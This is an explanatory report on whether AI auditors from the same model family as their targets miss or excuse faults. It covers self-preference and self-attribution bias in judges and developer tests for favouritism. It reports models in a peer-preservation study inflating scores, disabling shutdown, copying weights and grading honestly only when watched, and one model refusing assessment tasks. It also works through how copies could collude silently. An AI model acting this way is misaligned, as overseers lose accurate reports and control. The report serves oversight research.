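An auditor may have the bias it is supposed to find if it shares a base model with the model it audits. Both models start with the same weights, and later training may leave an early quirk in both. Subliminal learning could also pass a trait from one to the other if one is trained on the other's outputs.

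A model's name doesn't always show which other models it is related to or shares mistakes with. Wang and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as a DeepSeek model, but it is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own R1. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no public connection between the two models. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore recommend limiting an audit's independence rating when developers don't disclose their models' lineage.

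Models with different lineages can still make the same mistake if they receive the same misleading evidence, such as the false confessions in AuditBench.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Most of these studies measure how models judge answers, and none measures whether an auditor is more likely to miss a hidden goal in a related model. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does audit the behaviour of AI agents, using one DeepSeek model as the auditor and judge and another as one of the three targets. The researchers warn that using models from the same family may have affected their results, but did not measure the effect.

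Slater and colleagues came closer by having GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each run Petri audits of Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Judges from other model families scored the targets' reward hacking from 1 to 10. When Grok was the auditor and had no extra material to work from, the two targets averaged 3.9 and 4.8. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, both scored near the bottom of the scale. Because Grok drew more reward hacking out of both targets, its results when auditing itself don't show that a related auditor is better at drawing out misconduct, perhaps by guessing what will tempt the target. The study had no GPT target to complete the comparison. It also had no planted faults, so what each auditor missed is unknown.

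A full experiment would plant the same faults in targets from two families and have auditors from both families investigate every target. Suppose the auditors missed these invented shares of the faults:

| | Target from family A | Target from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor from family A | 45% | 40% |
| Auditor from family B | 30% | 35% |

On targets from family A, the related auditor's miss rate is 15 points higher than the unrelated auditor's. Much of this gap comes from the family A auditor being weaker in general. On targets from family B, the related auditor's miss rate is 5 points lower. Averaging the two differences, (15 − 5) ÷ 2, gives an effect of relatedness of 5 points. Averaging cancels any general difference between the auditors, and comparing them on the same targets cancels differences in how hard the targets are. A negative average would mean that relatedness reduces misses.

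In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to study which answers judges prefer, with four model families and 9,312 judgments. They found that a common measure of same-family preference mostly tracked answer quality (a correlation of 0.95), so they compared different judges on answers from the same family.

If the researchers plant the fault only in the finished target, a related auditor won't have it. The experiment would then test whether similar knowledge and standards make the fault harder to notice, but not whether inheriting the fault does. To test that, researchers could train a base model to favour Norvane, then build both a purchasing assistant and an auditor from it. They would build a second auditor from a copy of the base model that hadn't received this training. If only the first auditor missed the bias, the cause would be the inherited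 fault, since both auditors belong to the same family.

The experiment would also need unaltered targets, because auditors differ in strictness. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), auditors from three families checked the same 300 solutions for illegitimate shortcuts. Two flagged about 26%, and the third flagged 46%. Researchers could set each auditor's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, as METR did with its labelled transcripts. People, or a program with the answer key, should score the verdicts, since a judge model could add its own family effect.

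Each auditor should investigate each target several times. This would show whether two related auditors share more mistakes than two unrelated ones, and how close either pair comes to the overlap between repeated audits by the same auditor. The researchers could also give each auditor the evidence that the other collected. If an auditor recognises the target's bias in the other's evidence but not in its own audit, it failed to find the right evidence. If both auditors reject the same good evidence, they share an error of judgement. Some targets should deny a fault they know about and others should be unaware of it, because relatedness might matter more in one case.

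The main obstacle to measuring the effect of relatedness is having too few different faults to test. Pavlíček and colleagues calculate that with 300 claims they could reliably detect differences of about 4 to 10 points, depending on which procedures they compared. AuditBench has only 14 behaviours, and auditing the same behaviour many times doesn't show whether a result would hold for others. Researchers would probably need hundreds of planted faults to detect a 5-point effect, though a few dozen might be enough for a very large one.

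## Whether an AI auditor favours or colludes with a related model

An auditor that shares a target's blind spot can miss a fault while honestly looking for it. A related auditor might instead notice the fault but judge it leniently. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that models sometimes favour their own work or that of related models, and that some will falsify an assessment to save another model from shutdown. There is much less evidence that they protect related models in particular.

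### Three ways to arrive at a lenient report

Suppose two auditors review the purchasing assistant's record, and the one from the same model family as the assistant writes the milder report. It may have found the assistant's explanations convincing because they read like something it would write. It may have treated the recommendations as its own earlier work and defended them. Or it may have noticed the bias, concluded that a harsh report would stop the assistant from being used, and left the bias out. Only the last is collusion, but the report could look the same in all three cases.

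A researcher could tell them apart by changing one thing at a time and watching how lenient the auditor is:

| Change | If the cause is familiar text | If the cause is defending its own work | If the cause is knowing protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the record in another model's style | Less lenient | Perhaps less lenient | No change if it still knows whose record it is |
| Move the record out of the auditor's own earlier replies and into a new conversation | Little change | Less lenient | No change if it still knows whose record it is |
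| Tell the auditor that a bad report will shut the target down | Little change | Little change | More lenient |

The last test needs a control, because an honest auditor might also demand stronger evidence when more is at stake. The researcher could instead tell the auditor that the firm will lose a large contract if the report is bad. If the auditor reports the bias then and omits it only when the target faces shutdown, it can evidently detect the bias and is most likely protecting the target.

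### Judges prefer text they find predictable

The study by Awuni and colleagues, whose design could also serve for auditors, gives the clearest measurement of family preference. Judges from four families of open-weight models chose between pairs of answers, and no judge rated its own. For each family, Awuni and colleagues calculated

lift = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other three judges

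where support is the share of its comparisons that a family's answers won, with ties counted as half. Qwen's answers got 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a lift of 7.6 percentage points. The lift for Yi, the weakest family, was also 7.6 points, although the Yi judge supported Yi's answers no more than it supported everyone else's. Across the four families, the lift averaged 6.7 points and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. It didn't shrink when the researchers took account of which answers people preferred.

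The researchers also measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. On average, a judge gave each token about twice the probability when a related model had written the answer. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated effect of being related by 61%, so much of the preference seems to be associated with predictability. Predictability may not be the cause, since an answer could be predictable to a judge because it has qualities the judge was trained to favour.

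Other studies also find that AI judges favour related models. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers and those of related models higher than independent quality ratings justified. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found the preference even when judges had a list of criteria to apply.

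AI judges don't always favour related models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to score agents that explain how parts of a neural network work, which is close to what some auditors do. For explanation quality, the GPT judge gave the GPT agent 0.48, while the Gemini judge gave it 0.58. On a second measure, each judge scored its own family's agent 0.05 or 0.06 higher than the other judge did, but both ranked the agents in the same order.

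A preference of a few points could decide a close comparison between two models, but it probably wouldn't hide obvious sabotage. It is also smaller than some more ordinary faults in AI judges. When Awuni and colleagues showed their judges the same two answers in reverse order, the judges picked a different winner 55% of the time.

### Models go easier on what they have just done

A model can also judge the same text more leniently in a different context. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions such as code changes and emails. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared as something the model had just produced, and the model rated it in the same reply or the next one.

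Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, this bias made a model five times more likely to approve code in which it had followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. In a simulation where the model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just sent the email. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

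The bias was strongest for bad work, which a monitor most needs to catch. Given one working and one broken piece of code, a monitor should score the working one higher. The monitor did so for about 99% of pairs in new conversations, 92% when it rated its own code in the next reply, and 89% when it rated its own code in the same reply. Giving one model more room to reason did not consistently help.

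Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The large shifts came when the model had produced the action itself and could see it among its own replies. These shifts often disappeared when another model had produced the action, even if the researchers placed it among the rater's replies. A developer that tests a monitor on stored examples from other models could therefore overestimate how well the monitor will judge its own actions.

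A separate auditor mostly avoids this problem because it reads the target's record as outside material, but the problem remains when a target answers questions about its own conduct. If the auditor lets the purchasing assistant recommend Norvane and then asks in the same conversation whether the recommendation was fair, the assistant is rating its own work. The auditor would do better to show the recommendation to a copy of the assistant in a new conversation, much as Anthropic did when it investigated Mythos 5.

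For the same reason, self-attribution probably explains little of the leniency in the Hugging Face investigation, where the analysts read other agents' work. But Khullar and colleagues found smaller shifts in some cases where another source had produced the action, and they did not test very long transcripts.

The results resemble collusion, because a monitor approves a dangerous action when it recognises the action as its own. But the models tested are very unlikely to have been scheming, so a developer that catches a monitor approving a copy's misconduct can't conclude that the two conspired.

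### What developers find when they check

Anthropic tests for this kind of favouritism because it relies on Claude models to report how other Claude models behaved. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview warns that an auditor could collude with a target it recognises as Claude, on purpose or by accident.

For the test, Anthropic gave each model records of an agent at work. In some, the agent misled its user or gave itself extra permissions. The model had to score how safely the agent had behaved, and the prompt attributed each record either to Claude or to another company's model. A small Claude model that was not being tested had actually written all the records.

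Claude Haiku 4.5 scored records more leniently when it believed Claude had written them, especially if its instructions included a reminder that it was Claude too. Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of four versions of the test. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was under 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

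An outside test found no favouritism either. *The Quiet Bundling* gave coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI 25 pieces of code of varying quality and randomly attributed each one to Claude, OpenAI's Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Attributing code to an agent's own company did not raise that agent's rating of it.

These results about labels are reassuring, but labels may be the wrong thing to test. Khullar and colleagues found that being told who wrote a text has little effect on a model's judgement, while recognising the text as its own has a large one. Awuni and colleagues linked preference for models of the same family to the text itself. Anthropic deliberately excluded both influences by using the same records under both labels and leaving out the model that wrote them. An auditor could therefore pass and still favour text written by a related model. A low score also had no consequences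 in the test, so a model inclined to protect a related one had little reason to do so.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) comes closer to a test on real audits. Five models (two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google) each served as both auditor and judge, and together assessed 14 targets. Anthropic found slight evidence of family bias. As a judge, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI targets as less misaligned than the other judges did, but mostly agreed with them about the remaining targets. OpenAI's o4-mini was more lenient than the other judges in general, which doesn't favour one family.

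Petri's main results average the scores of all five judges, which reduces family bias but doesn't remove it. If every judge favoured its own family by one point, Claude and OpenAI targets would each gain 0.4 points, Google's would gain 0.2, and targets from developers with no judge on the panel, such as Grok, would gain nothing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) also uses models from more than one developer as its two auditors and three judges, but it doesn't report family bias separately.

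OpenAI describes a test of whether GPT-6.2 agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. This test would detect one kind of cooperation between models, but not an auditor that judges a related model leniently without being asked to. OpenAI's overview of how it measures alignment doesn't mention a test for such leniency.

### Models that protected another model from shutdown

The strongest evidence that AI models knowingly protect other models comes from a spring 2026 study by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the researchers gave seven leading models jobs at a fictional company. Each model had to assess another AI agent or manage the files that contained it, and doing the job properly would lead to that agent's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent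 the shutdown.

In one task, the model scored 20 of the other agent's answers against a benchmark. The researchers had chosen the answers so that an honest score would fall below the shutdown threshold. In another, it graded a year of financial results, where steady losses called for a C, which meant shutdown. Some models inflated the scores. Others disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the agent's weights to another server. Some also graded honestly when they believed people were watching but protected the agent when they believed nobody was.

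All seven models protected the other agent to some degree. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials with an agent it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied another agent's weights in up to 97% of trials. Kahn gives no rate for false assessments, which matter most for auditing. Inflated scores are harder to count than copied files, because a model can give too high a score by mistake. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, therefore reports inflated scores as a difference from a baseline.

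The models' reasoning shows that at least some of the inflation was deliberate. Gemini 3 Flash weighed an accurate score against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons to accept wrong answers and noted that this would lift the score above the threshold. In the replication, when Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 protected another agent, it nearly always acknowledged a conflict with its instructions in its reasoning and justified going ahead, according to a classification by GPT-4.1-mini.

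Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, refused tasks that would lead to another agent's shutdown, called them unethical and argued that the agent deserved an appeal. This interferes with the assessment, but it is not collusion, because the developer learns that the model objects, whereas a colluding model would give the agent a good score and show no sign of objecting.

### How far the peer study applies to audits

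The study's scenarios make the motive unusually clear. The model reads in a company file or a stored memory how well it and the other agent have worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Under the rules, the other agent's survival depends on the assessment. A model might treat this as a story about loyalty and act out its part, and the researchers list role-playing among the possible explanations. They also suggest that models may have learned too broad an idea of harm from safety training, or may have a real motive to preserve one another.

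Google DeepMind had raised a related objection to earlier experiments in which models tried to avoid their own shutdown. It found that the behaviour almost vanished without prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Song replies that the peer experiments contained no such language. Song's team also ran the file-copying scenarios in software that companies use to run real agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the weights. This answers the objection about prompts, but the agent in danger and its history with the model were still invented.

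The replication supports the direction of the results more than their size. It tested five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. In most scenarios, models again gave more protection to agents they had worked well with. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original team then reran Gemini 3 Flash with its set-up unchanged and also got results that differed from its original ones. Google may have altered the model in the meantime, so the 99.7% figure is a poor guide to what a user would see today.

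A further experiment in the replication bears more directly on collusion between related models. The researchers replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, and kept everything else the same. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI. The models seem to have been reluctant to let an assessment hurt anyone they had a relationship with, which would explain the result without loyalty to other AIs.

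The results provide even less evidence about whether models favour their own family. Kahn doesn't report whether the endangered agent belonged to the same family as the model assessing it, and the replication didn't compare related agents with unrelated ones. If the protection comes from sympathy that many developers' models share, an auditor from another family might also protect the agent.

anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* takes the results as a sign that protecting peers is inherent in highly capable models. The replication gives some reason for doubt. Among five Qwen 3.5 models, with between 2 billion and 397 billion parameters, the smaller ones generally protected other agents more. More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2.

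Training may also change the form of protection without reducing it. In the small open model OLMo-3-7B, the combined rate of the four behaviours stayed between 15 and 18% through three stages of training. Copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while behaving honestly only under monitoring rose from 0.7% to 5.0%, so a developer that tested only for copied weights would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

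Not telling the auditor how its verdict will affect the target could remove much of the motive to protect it. A capable auditor may guess anyway, since developers write publicly about retraining and withdrawing models. But an ordinary audit lacks the shared history that made protection stronger in these experiments.

### Whether copies could collude without communicating

Researchers who study scheming worry about collusion that doesn't require models to communicate or feel loyalty to each other. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to reason the same way about the same situation. A misaligned target could expect its auditor to keep quiet because it would do so in the auditor's place, and the auditor could work out that the target expected this. *Automated alignment evaluations have a place when used* suggests that a scheming auditor might favour its own family by asking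 easy questions, which would leave no false statement in the record.

The argument depends on how the auditor thinks about its choice. Suppose each copy serves once as auditor and once as target. It gains 3 if its auditor withholds a report of its misconduct, and loses 1 if it withholds a report itself. If the copies choose independently, an auditor that withholds loses 1 and gains nothing by it, so it should report. If the copies reliably choose alike, an auditor that withholds can expect the same treatment as a target, for a net gain of 3 − 1 = 2, so the copies would arrive at mutual silence by reasoning alone.

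One reply is that identical reasoning doesn't guarantee a shared goal. A model trying to avoid its own shutdown gains nothing directly by saving a copy, and may do better by exposing it. The auditor and target are also often different models. If the purchasing assistant acquired its preference for Norvane in its last stage of training, an auditor built from an earlier version has no reason to protect that preference. The peer study weakens this reply somewhat, because models there protected agents without any sign of a common plan. A general belief that shutdown is wrong might have the same effect as a shared goal.

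The auditor must also recognise related models from their writing or behaviour, because if it protects every model, it will fail tests on other developers' models. The results on familiar text suggest that models have some of the information they would need to do this. But favouring predictable text is much easier than identifying the model that wrote it and choosing to lie on its behalf.

Finally, the auditor has to stay consistent under checks it can't see. Suppose a developer hides 20 obvious faults among the records of related models, and the auditor randomly suppresses a fifth of the faults it sees. Its chance of reporting all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. A missed fault could still be an honest error, so the developer should also give the auditor the same faults in records that appear to come from another model family. If the auditor misses them only in the related models' records, and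 rewording those records makes no difference, it becomes more plausible that the auditor is protecting those models.

This check fails if the auditor can tell planted faults from real ones and behaves well only on the planted ones. Recent models often suspect when they are being tested, so this protection may weaken. However, nobody has yet demonstrated an auditor silently colluding with a copy in a real audit, and such collusion would require all three conditions to hold at once.

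### Outside auditors and the models they use

An obvious remedy is to have someone else do the audit. Anthropic and OpenAI tried this in June and July 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. The targets were four OpenAI models and, for comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 with fewer safeguards, held about 1,250 long conversations with each target. Ordinary Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations.

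OpenAI's o3 did about as well as the Claude models or better on most tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests. A judge with a strong bias towards its own family would probably not have rated o3 so well, but the result can't rule out a smaller bias. The judge did not see which model it was scoring unless the model identified itself. Hiding the names removes the effect of labels, but a Claude judge may still have found Claude's writing more familiar. Scores from a judge outside both families would have helped to show whether the Claude judge was biased.

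The exchange gave each company a new set of tests, designed by people who had not trained the models. But Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that required access to the OpenAI models' private reasoning, and they knew their own models better, so they avoided precise comparisons between the companies. The companies shared their results with each other before publication, which helps to correct mistakes. Competitors that audit each other may still have reasons to be too harsh or too polite.

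In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both moved towards having outside auditors work inside the company. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Auditors with this kind of access may be able to compare a model's claims with internal records that outsiders never see.

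METR's investigators were independent of OpenAI when they studied the Hugging Face attack, but they relied on OpenAI's own model to read the records and had no safeguard against that model deceiving them. Relying on the developer's model is hard to avoid because there is so much to read. According to Hall and Thompson, the team repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise its usage limit, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Few outside organisations could supply that much computing power themselves.

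Conversely, a developer's own staff could use a rival's model to audit their systems. This would guard against favouritism between related models, but not against a manager who wants a clean report. An independent tool does not by itself remove these risks. Anthropic has handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that no AI developer controls it, but whoever runs Petri still chooses the auditor and judge models.

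An embedded assessor could get some of both kinds of independence by running an open-weight model from another family on the developer's computers, where confidential transcripts would stay. That model might read transcripts less well, but it wouldn't have to read them all. The assessor could give it the episodes that the verdict depends on and a random sample of those the main analyst dismissed, then have people read the cases where the two disagree. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company, but they still consider the question open.
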